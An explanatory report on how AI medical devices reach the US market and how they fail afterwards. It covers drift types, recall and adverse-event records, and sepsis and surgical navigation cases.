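# Post-Market Failures of AI Medical Devices: What They Show About Model Drift and the Monitoring of General AI

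## How AI medical devices reach the market and how they can change afterwards

An AI medical device is software, sold alone or inside a machine such as a scanner, that uses a model trained on data to help clinicians detect, predict or treat disease. Some devices mark possible tumours on X-rays. Others move a suspected stroke to the front of a radiologist's queue, or estimate from hospital records which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which of these products may be sold, and it does most of its review before they go on sale. Hospitals then use the products for years, while their patients, equipment and routines change.

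AI medical devices can fail in use for several reasons. People often blame "drift", meaning that the world no longer matches the data used to build the model. But a device may also have worked badly at a hospital from its first day there, or a software update may have broken it. Developers of general AI systems such as chatbots and agents face a similar problem, since their products also stay in use long after testing ends. Medicine has a longer record of such failures, and understanding it requires some knowledge of what the FDA checks and how people measure a model's performance.

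### The three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from Class I (lowest) to Class III (highest). A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a comparable product is already on sale.

Most makers use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker chooses a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and shows that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. According to the FDA, this means that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate and either has the same technological characteristics or differs only in ways that raise no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness. If it differs, data must also show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker does not have to show that patients do better with the device than without it.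 The FDA usually decides within 90 days.

The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk, for which "there is no legally marketed predicate device", according to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*. The FDA creates a new device type and can attach special controls, which are conditions that every later device of that type must meet. The first device can then serve as a predicate for others. Premarket approval, the strictest route, is for high-risk devices and requires the maker to supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

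A device authorized through De Novo can serve as the predicate for a later 510(k) clearance, as happened with sepsis software. In April 2024 the FDA (2024) granted a De Novo request for Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device through 510(k), with the ImmunoScore as its predicate. The ImmunoScore produces a single score from up to 22 inputs, for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Bayesian Health's device uses 115 inputs and recalculates the risk throughout every adult patient's stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Bayesian Health argued that these differences raised no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA found the devices substantially equivalent.

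It did so although the device had missed one of the company's targets. Before the study, the company had required the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% for both the share of septic patients flagged and the share of other patients left unflagged. The device flagged 79.4% of septic patients, with a lower bound of 74.2%, and left 89.5% of other patients unflagged, with a lower bound of 88.8%. The clearance was based instead on "the totality of device performance".

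The FDA keeps a public list of AI devices authorized through any of the three routes. The update of 4 September 2026 brought it to 1,614 entries, covering decisions up to 29 June (IntuitionLabs, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 2026). Of these, 1,553 came through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval (Mesko, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, 2026). Radiology accounts for 1,230. The FDA authorized 42 AI devices in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025 alone.

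The list is incomplete because the FDA compiles it by searching public summaries and device codes for AI-related terms, so it can miss a product whose summary never mentions AI. An entry shows that a maker may sell the device, but not how many hospitals use it. Mesko found no authorized device that uses generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. The FDA (2026) had asked for public comment the month before on how to regulate such devices, including how to monitor them after sale.

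### What the evidence before sale consists of

Makers of AI devices more often test them on stored scans or records whose correct answers are already known than in prospective studies, where researchers enrol patients first and then observe what happens to them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device on the FDA's list up to 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

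A search of this kind misses studies that nobody registered or published, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher, but they would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Lunde attributes the gap to the predicate system, to financial incentives that do not reward trials, and to the difficulty of running trials across many hospitals. The predicate system contributes through its legal standard, because if a maker can enter the market by matching an older product on stored data, a trial adds cost and delay without any further permission to sell.

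Devices can be tested without trials. Bayesian's study covered 7,732 hospital visits at four hospitals. A computer program screened out visits with no sign of infection or related organ damage, and physicians judged the rest without seeing the program's result. Their judgement served as the reference label, the best available account of what was true in each case. Such a study gives a fair estimate of accuracy at those four hospitals in that period, but it doesn't show how the device will perform at other hospitals, or at the same four some years later.

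Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review where the maker already had a related cleared device. In return, the maker would monitor its products in use, publish information about them and train users. The FDA refused on 17 September 2026, according to 康 (2026) in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*. The agency held that neither the petition nor the public comments had shown that review before sale was unnecessary. Makers therefore cannot offer post-market monitoring as a substitute for pre-market evaluation.

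### Measuring performance

Most of the common measures can be calculated from a table of the results of Bayesian's study, scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded. Each hospital visit counts as one patient.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 101 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 869 | 875 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the device flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 869 of 970, or about 90%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct, here 24 of 125, or 19%. About four in five flagged patients do not have sepsis because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by more than thirty to one, so an error rate of about 10% among them produces 101 false alarms, compared with 24 correct alerts.

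The result also depends on whether one counts flags or patients, because Bayesian's device can flag the same patient several times. The study counted a flag as correct only if it came within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis. Of 1,895 individual flags, 221 (11.7%) met that test. A nurse who responds to every flag will see this rate, which is lower than the per-patient one.

The table describes one alarm threshold. Many models produce a score, and a hospital can set the threshold higher to reduce false alarms or lower to miss fewer cases. The **AUC** (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. With 30 cases and 970 non-cases, there are 29,100 pairs, and the AUC is the share the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance,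 and 1 is perfect.

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten has the condition. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk from a well-calibrated model would make the predictions too low but leave the order of the patients, and so the AUC, unchanged. A hospital that monitors only the AUC would not notice. The public summary for Bayesian's device contains neither an AUC nor a calibration result, since the device outputs a flag and not a risk score.

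### Locked models in a changing world

Most models in cleared devices are locked, meaning that the maker fixes the parameters before release and the same input gives the same output until the maker issues a new version. Indirect evidence that most are locked comes from IntuitionLabs, which reports that 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had a predetermined change control plan, under which the FDA agrees in advance to listed changes to a model. A locked model's performance can still change, because it also depends on the patients and the data.

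Statisticians describe such changes with two symbols. X stands for the inputs the model receives, such as age, laboratory values or the pixels of a scan. Y stands for the outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease. The joint distribution of the two factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of disease given the inputs, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like in patients with and without the disease. Drift is a change in the joint distribution of X and Y over time after deployment. Its main forms differ in which part of the distribution changes and which stays the same.

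In **covariate shift**, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Suppose a hospital opens a geriatric unit and its patients become older on average. An 85-year-old with a given blood pressure and white cell count is as likely to have sepsis as before, but the hospital now treats more such people. If the training data included few of them, the model's estimates for them may be poor, which would lower its average accuracy.

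In **concept drift**, P(Y|X) itself changes. A sepsis model may treat an order for a lactate blood test as a warning sign, because doctors tend to order the test when they are worried about a patient. If the hospital then makes the test routine for every patient with a fever, an order signals a lower risk than before, and the model raises too many alarms. A new medical definition of sepsis also changes P(Y|X), because doctors then label identical patients differently.

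In **prevalence shift**, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Pneumonia becomes more common in winter among people who come for chest X-rays, while a lung with pneumonia looks much the same in January as in July. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on P(X|Y), so at a fixed threshold they hold steady. Positive predictive value does not. With π for the prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

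At the 3% prevalence in the table, the positive predictive value is 19%. If prevalence fell to 1%, the same device would flag about 8 true cases and 103 false ones per 1,000 patients, and the value would drop to 7%. At 10% prevalence, it would be about 46%. Clinicians could reasonably conclude that the device had become much worse or much better, though its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones had not changed.

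Prevalence shift, like concept drift, changes the risk that goes with a given set of inputs, because P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X) by Bayes' rule. The model's calibration therefore suffers. After a pure prevalence shift, an analyst who knows the new prevalence can correct every predicted risk with one formula, but concept drift requires new data because the relation the model learned no longer holds. Real events often combine several forms of shift. The lactate rule above, for example, changes both how often the test appears in the records and what it means.

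Other kinds of failure can look like drift in a hospital's statistics. In a **transfer failure**, the model performs poorly at a new site from the first day because the site differs from those where the maker built or tested it. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which a widely used sepsis predictor did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The same mathematics describes transfer failure and drift, except that transfer failure compares two places instead of two dates. A hospital that doesn't measure the model's performance in the first months of use cannot tell later whether the model deteriorated or never worked well there.

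An **update failure** comes from a change to the model, or to the software or equipment around it. For example, a new version of a hospital's record system might start sending temperatures in Celsius to a model that expects Fahrenheit. A statistical test would correctly detect a change in P(X), but retraining the model would be the wrong response, because the fault is in the connection between the two systems and an engineer can fix it there.

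The FDA requires some of this work for sepsis software. The special controls in the ImmunoScore order require every maker of such a device to monitor its performance in real use, detect changes, and identify "sources of performance changes between validation and the real-world environment over time". Makers must also have procedures for telling users how the device currently performs, but the order does not require them to publish their monitoring results.

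### Clinical AI that the FDA has not cleared

These duties apply only to software that is legally a medical device, and a good deal of clinical AI has reached hospitals without FDA review. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took certain decision support software out of the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

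- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a monitoring instrument.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, whether about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

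Because of the first condition, the FDA keeps its authority over software that reads scans. A tool that works from ordinary hospital records is more likely to qualify for the exemption, and whether it does depends mostly on the last two conditions.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the law. Under one change that loosened the guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

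Lawyers describe the guidance's treatment of urgent decisions, which matters most for sepsis, differently. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of time-critical decisions and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* states that software for time-critical decisions is still a device. The accounts are probably compatible, because the deleted passage concerned the third condition, whether software merely supports a professional, while AGG connects urgency to the fourth, independent review. A clinician with minutes to act has little time to check a model's reasoning. The CITI Program, a training organization, also lists sepsis alerts among the functions that the guidance treats as devices.

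Hospitals began using AI sepsis tools before this reading of the law was in place. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the Epic Sepsis Model is part of Epic Systems' electronic record software, and according to Malcom, more than half of US hospitals use the model. It spread without FDA clearance. MedCity News (2026) notes that hospitals have used many sepsis tools without clearance, as general decision support.

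Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis* lists two products in the FDA's category for sepsis prediction software as of June 2026, the ImmunoScore and Bayesian's device. Epic's model is not listed, although a later clearance, or one under another category, would not appear there. The FDA regulates some blood tests for sepsis separately. Clearance has begun to bring a financial advantage. Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had approved an additional payment for its device.

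The makers of the two authorized products must report adverse events to the FDA and keep a monitoring plan, but a company whose sepsis model falls within the exemption has to do neither, no matter how many hospitals use it.

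## What the recall record shows

When a manufacturer finds a fault in an FDA-regulated device, it may have to recall the device, and the FDA then records the recall in a public database. Several research teams have used these records to count failures of AI devices. Their results depend heavily on what the records contain and how each team counted.

### How to read an entry

The maker of a recalled device may take it back or correct it where it is. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* lists adjusting settings, changing a label and notifying patients as examples of corrections. Companies start most recalls themselves, and the FDA has rarely had to order one. The legal definition in the FDA's *Device Recall Overview* counts an action as a recall only if the FDA considers the product to violate the laws the agency administers.

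The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. The numbering runs the opposite way from that of device classes, so Class I is the most serious:

- **Class I:** there is a reasonable chance that the product will cause serious health problems or death.
- **Class II:** the product may cause a temporary or reversible health problem, or there is a slight chance that it will cause a serious one.
- **Class III:** the product is not likely to cause any health problem or injury.

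All the individual recalls described below are Class II. One of them concerns TruDi, a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. These are the main fields of the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023):

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Recall number | Z-0127-2024 |
| Dates | Started by the maker on 21 September 2023, posted on 20 October 2023 |
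| Product | TruDi with software version 2.3.1, when used with two models of curette (a scraping instrument) |
| Manufacturer's reason | The curette's tip is not where the screen shows it, which may lead to longer surgery, a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull |
| FDA-determined cause | Software Design Change |
| Action | Stop using the curette with the system until version 2.3.2 is installed |
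| Quantity | 141 |

The recall record includes the manufacturer's reason, a free-text description of what goes wrong and whom it might harm, and the FDA-determined cause, a category from a fixed list for how the fault arose. Despite its name, the FDA-determined cause comes mostly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer does the analysis and the FDA checks that the reasoning makes sense, according to Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. The FDA can change the category until it closes the recall.

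Together, the two fields show that the TruDi recall was an update failure, since a software change put the tip in the wrong place and the next version corrected it. The entry doesn't mention machine learning, although TruDi uses it. A navigation system also has to track each instrument and account for its shape, and an error in either could cause the same fault without involving a trained model.

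### Reports and lawsuits about TruDi

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when its maker Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI. The software now used machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received eight reports about the device before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury, and has received at least 100 since. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two of those patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

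Both stroke patients have sued in Texas over operations in June 2022 and May 2023, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One plaintiff claims that the product was arguably safer before the AI was added. The patient operated on in 2023 also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi, its AI and any injury. Reuters could not verify the plaintiffs' claims. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

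The reports rose from roughly three a year to 25 a year. This increase does not show that the AI was responsible, mainly because it does not account for the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi about nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation stayed the same. Use of a young product could grow that much, but the reports are not enough to establish whether it did. The curette recall suggests that Acclarent also changed other things in those years, and hospital staff may have become more willing to report problems after hearing of others. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. A fair test would compare reports per operation across software versions, ideally with the machine learning functions switched on in some operations and off in others.

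The recall does little to settle the matter because it concerns a curette and one version of the software, while both lawsuits are about operations in which the surgeon widens a sinus with a balloon.

### How many AI devices makers have recalled

In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list against the recall database. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a fault that affects five products can count five times.

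Lee and colleagues used the makers' stated reasons to class 109 of the events as diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 as delays or losses of function, 14 as physical hazards and 13 as biochemical hazards. A diagnostic error can occur even when the model works as designed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons for recall that include flipped images, software that may bring up another patient's scan, and badly made chemical probes that gave false positives, any of which could cause such an error.

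The number of recalled units is even harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues counted almost 1.8 million, most of them recalled for diagnostic error or for delayed or lost function. But one 2021 recall of Medtronic's Reveal LINQ heart monitor covered 666,210 devices, according to RecallCheck's *Medtronic Reveal LINQ LNQ11 / PA96000*. If that recall is among the 182 events, one fault accounts for more than a third of the units.

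Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. This figure is the share of recalls that came early, not the chance that a device will be recalled, although Reuters reported it as "about twice the recall rate". Makers recalled only 3.4% of the devices within a year of clearance and an estimated 8.2% within five years. Recalls were probably concentrated in the first year partly because many of the devices were new to the market, and a device on sale for eighteen months cannot yet have had a recall in its third year. Even so, the number of early recalls suggests that slow drift is not the main cause.

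Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, arrived at a lower count of 43 recalled devices out of 903, or 4.8%. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorization. The team reused a dataset from Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The four available counts compare as follows:

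| Study | Devices examined | Devices recalled | Recalls counted | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 | 182 | Recall entries matched in November 2024 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 | Each device once | Recalls up to 31 August 2024 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 | 113 | Devices cleared by July 2023, recalls up to November 2024 |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 | 510(k) devices authorized by March 2024 |

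Much of the apparent disagreement comes from whether a study counts recalls or recalled devices. The 60 devices in Lee's study had three recalls each on average, and a few had far more. In Lin's study, a single device had 27 of the 113 recalls. It is less clear why Lee and colleagues found 60 recalled devices and Ren and colleagues found 43, since their device lists were nearly the same. Lee's study covered 47 more devices and almost three more months of recalls, but that probably explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from how each team matched recall entries to devices. For example, matching by submission number misses any entry that doesn't give one.

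### Clinical validation and hardware

Lee's team and Ren's team both asked whether makers more often recall devices that reached the market with little evidence. Lee and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices without reported clinical validation compared with devices that had it. Because recalls are uncommon, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of probabilities, so devices without reported validation were nearly three times as likely to be recalled.

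The odds ratio for recall was 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) for devices from publicly traded companies. These companies made 53.2% of the devices and had 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press them to launch products faster. But public companies may also make more of the large machines, which have more parts that can fail, or be quicker to record a fix as a recall.

Ren and colleagues provide only weak support for the link with validation. Devices whose public documents do not state whether the maker did a clinical performance study had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning that their estimated rate of recall over time was 39% higher than that of devices whose documents report such a study. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so under their model, there is a 95% probability that the true rate was between 16% lower and about three and a half times as high.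 Ren and colleagues treated this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which allows a one in five chance that there is no increase.

Their unadjusted figures are much closer to Lee's. Makers had recalled 17 of the 218 devices explicitly listed as having no clinical performance study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%), an odds ratio of 3.2. The gap is much smaller once the model adjusts for other device features. For a typical combination of hardware and software with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals around the two figures overlap almost completely. Part of this narrowing comes from the statistical method, which shrinks weak effects to avoid mistaking noise for a signal, so a modest link may still exist.

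Hardware is probably also part of the explanation. Makers had recalled 29 of the 239 products that combine software with a physical device (12.1%), but only 14 of the 664 standalone software products (2.1%). The hazard ratio was 4.45 (interval 1.92 to 10.66), the strongest result in the study. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for hardware. If products with hardware are also less likely to have a clinical study, hardware accounts for some of the effect they attribute to missing validation.

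Many recalls of "AI devices" therefore have little to do with AI. Lin's list includes a faulty locking mechanism, a cracked probe handle, and lubricating grease that showed up as dots or lines in images of the head. The 14 standalone products are a better starting point for finding out how often the AI itself fails, although ordinary software bugs can affect those too.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that problems with how people use the devices most often trigger recalls. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported problem of this kind. But the researchers recorded only whether a problem was reported during the study period, not whether the report came before the recall. Some of the reports were field safety notices, which makers send to European customers to tell them about a corrective action. Such a notice may just announce the same recall in Europe.

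### The causes on record

Chen and colleagues tallied the FDA-determined causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. "Software design" accounted for 68 of them (42%), compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices. Makers were still investigating another 37 (23%). Device design accounted for 13, and process design and process control for 11 each. Changes to software, suppliers, labels or manufacturing caused 11 (7%), of which only seven were due to software changes.

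These figures suggest that makers recall AI devices more often for faults in the original design than for faults introduced by an update. But "software design" could cover faults as different as a wrong dose calculation, a program that will not start and a model that misses too many cancers. A high share of the recalls are also still under investigation and may have other causes.

None of the 42 categories that Chen and colleagues found across all 510(k) recalls refers to drift. The closest may be "software in the use environment", which accounts for 93 recalls of non-AI devices and no recalls of AI devices. They acknowledge that the public databases lack full information on how performance changes over time. Even so, they describe AI devices as systems that keep adapting after sale, a description that does not fit the many cleared products whose models are locked.

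### Whether any recall names drift

A maker could still describe drift in its own words in the field for the recall's reason. Heart monitors are a natural place to look because their main task is to detect abnormal rhythms. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic LINQ II* (2021) says that an implanted monitor fails to detect slow rhythms, pauses and certain extra beats. The problem began with a partial electrical reset, after which detection appeared to be on but was off, though the stated reason alone could suggest a failing algorithm. Medtronic estimated that 0.21% of the 21,685 recalled monitors, or about 46, had had such a reset. It had no fix for monitors already in patients until August 2023, more than two years later. The FDA categorized the cause as "Software design".

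Medtronic also sells an AI system that checks the monitors' alerts. According to Innolitics' *Reveal LINQ Insertable Cardiac Monitor, LINQ II Insertable Cardiac Monitor*, a clearance that covers this system dates from April 2023. The recall cites a different clearance, so it probably did not involve the system.

Radiology triage software has even fewer failures on record. The FDA's *TPLC* page for this software, which collects the records for one type of device, lists 65 clearances but no recalls or adverse event reports for the period it covers. The equivalent page for uroflowmeters, which measure urine flow, lists both. This may be because triage software fails in ways that are hard to notice. When it misses a stroke, the scan stays in its ordinary place in the queue until a radiologist reads it, so nothing appears to have malfunctioned.

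A few recalls are closer to complaints about accuracy. One of the 40 recalled devices in Lin's study was recalled for "low sensitivity", which delayed diagnosis and treatment. That wording could equally describe a device whose sensitivity had declined or one that had missed cases since its launch. Published premarket results might help distinguish the two, but Windecker and colleagues found sensitivity and specificity figures for only three of their 43 recalled devices.

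In October 2025 the maker of DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors assess possible skin cancers, recalled it because it could give incorrect results. Only nine of 343 units were affected, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0583-2026 Class II Ongoing*. A fault in so few units suggests a problem with the instruments, since drift in a shared model would not normally affect only nine of them.

The closest match to drift is a recall of Emano Flow, a smartphone app that estimates the flow and volume of urine from its sound. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Emano Flow* (2026), the maker had trained the model on audio with 44,100 samples per second. From 22 March to 29 May 2026, the app recorded 48,000 per second. If a program processes such a recording at the lower rate, each second is stretched to about 1.09 seconds and every pitch is about 8% too low. The app usually overestimated both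 flow and volume.

This was an update failure, so the FDA's category, "Software Design Change", is accurate. New versions of the app changed the inputs to a model that had not itself changed. This resembles drift, but the patients were the same as before. The maker corrected the app on 29 May and later sent clinics corrected versions of the affected reports. The public entry appeared on 22 July, four months after the first faulty recording.

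ProudP is another app that measures urine flow from sound. An iPhone feature for hearing aids and AirPods could alter the recording before the app analysed it, which made the readings too low. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ProudP* (2022) gives the cause as "Software design". Both apps received altered sound, though for different reasons, but their recalls are listed under different causes, and a researcher could not tell from either category that the problem was in the input.

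Drift does not appear by name in any of these entries. That is weak evidence that drift is rare, because a maker can respond to it without a recall. A locked model still does what its maker specified after a hospital's patients change, so the maker may see no defect to correct. If the maker retrains the model, it may consider the new version an improvement, and the FDA does not count device enhancements as recalls.

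## What adverse event reports can and cannot show

A maker recalls a device after deciding that something is wrong with it, but an adverse event report requires only a suspicion that a device contributed to a death or serious injury, or a malfunction that could do so if it happened again. Reports could therefore reveal failures that never led to a recall. The FDA has long published them in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database, which several research teams have searched for AI devices.

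### Who has to report, and what

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes, have a legal duty to report. Patients and clinicians may also send in reports voluntarily. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* and an article by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describe these duties:

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction |
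|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer |
| User facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | No duty |

A hospital that catches an AI error before it hurts anyone has no duty to report it, and the manufacturer may never hear of it.

Under *21 C.F.R. Subpart A*, a device malfunctions when it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. These specifications include every claim in the device's labeling. The manufacturer has to report a malfunction only if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury.

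The test for deaths and serious injuries is broader, requiring only that the device "may have been a factor". The rules count bad design, poor labeling and user error as well as breakdowns. Under the FDA guidance that RAPS quotes, however, the manufacturer can keep the details in its own complaint files if user error alone explains an event and nobody died or suffered a serious injury.

The FDA does not verify that the device caused the reported event. It warns users of MAUDE not to use the reports to calculate rates of adverse events, compare devices, or assess whether a rate has changed over time. The last warning matters most here, because drift would appear as a change in the failure rate.

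The FDA announced in March 2026 that its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) would replace MAUDE in May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a consultant's guide from June, describes the change as complete. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) explains that reporting duties stay the same. The law firm expected AEMS to offer device reports back to 1986, whereas MAUDE showed ten years, and to let users graph them. It also warned that easier access would lead more people to misread the data. A graph of reports over time makes a comparison that the FDA advises against.

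### What the reports on AI devices contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 cleared AI devices. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microorganisms in patient samples accounts for 319 of the reports, and DarioHealth's blood glucose meter accounts for 275. The remaining 349 reports can cover at most 349 devices, so most of the 823 can't have had any.

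Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but their table contradicts this. The table groups the 943 reports by product code, the FDA's label for a type of device. The four largest codes hold 776 reports, or 82%, so four devices cannot account for more than that. It takes twelve codes to pass 98%. The reports are still highly concentrated, so any average across "AI devices" mostly reflects a handful of products.

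We can also learn little about AI from those products. Most reports on the bioMérieux machine concern misidentified microorganisms, and many of these errors seem to come from gaps in the library of known profiles that the machine compares each sample with. Many of the Dario reports describe user mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. Babic and colleagues add that a product may have many reports because its maker is unusually careful about filing them.

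Manufacturers classified 857 of the reports (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. For devices without AI, 77% of reports were classified as malfunctions. Both people who died were Dario users whose spouses had called the company. One spouse said the death was unrelated to the meter, and the other gave no sign that the meter was involved. Under the FDA's rule, neither report belongs in the death category.

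Babic and colleagues also argue that a report from January 2019 should not have been classified as "Injury", because HeartFlow's software was not at fault. The software, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan, had given a negative result for a patient who later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow traced the false negative to an analyst's mistake. But the rules count user error as a way a device can contribute to an injury, so HeartFlow arguably chose the right category. The category was never meant to show whether an algorithm failed, and researchers who use it for that purpose will draw wrong conclusions.

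Many of the reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter is a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, since Babic and colleagues' counts for that field, 610 of 943, come to 65%. The glucose meter, which people use at home, may also explain part of the difference between AI devices and others.

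Without these facts, an investigator can't easily tell one kind of failure from another. A cluster of reports from one hospital would suggest a transfer failure, but no report gives the location. Reports that begin soon after a new release suggest an update failure, but a third of the reports have no date. The FDA's list of MAUDE fields includes a lot number and an expiry date but no separate field for the software version, so a reader can learn the version only if someone mentioned it in the description.

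### How often the AI was at fault

Since the official categories don't answer this question, some researchers have read the descriptions one by one. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 on machine learning devices. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. Two investigators independently classified what went wrong in each event and the consequences, then settled their disagreements.

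Of the 266 reported events, 218 (82%) were attributed to problems with the data going into the device. In 203 of those, the device captured no data at all, so they are not evidence of drift or even of bad inputs. Parts broke, scans stopped halfway, and the arm of an X-ray machine moved without a command. The device captured data with errors, such as images with missing portions, in only 15 events. Errors in the algorithm's processing were the main contributor to another 25 events, about 9%. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports.

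Only 18 events came from problems with how people used the devices, but 10 of them (56%) involved harm. Of the 248 events that came from the device itself, 33 (13%) involved harm. Events from use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

The reporting rules probably explain some of this difference. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it could cause serious harm if it happened again, but they need not report a harmless user error. The database therefore contains many harmless device problems and few harmless use problems, so the ratio among all events may be much lower than the ratio among reported ones.

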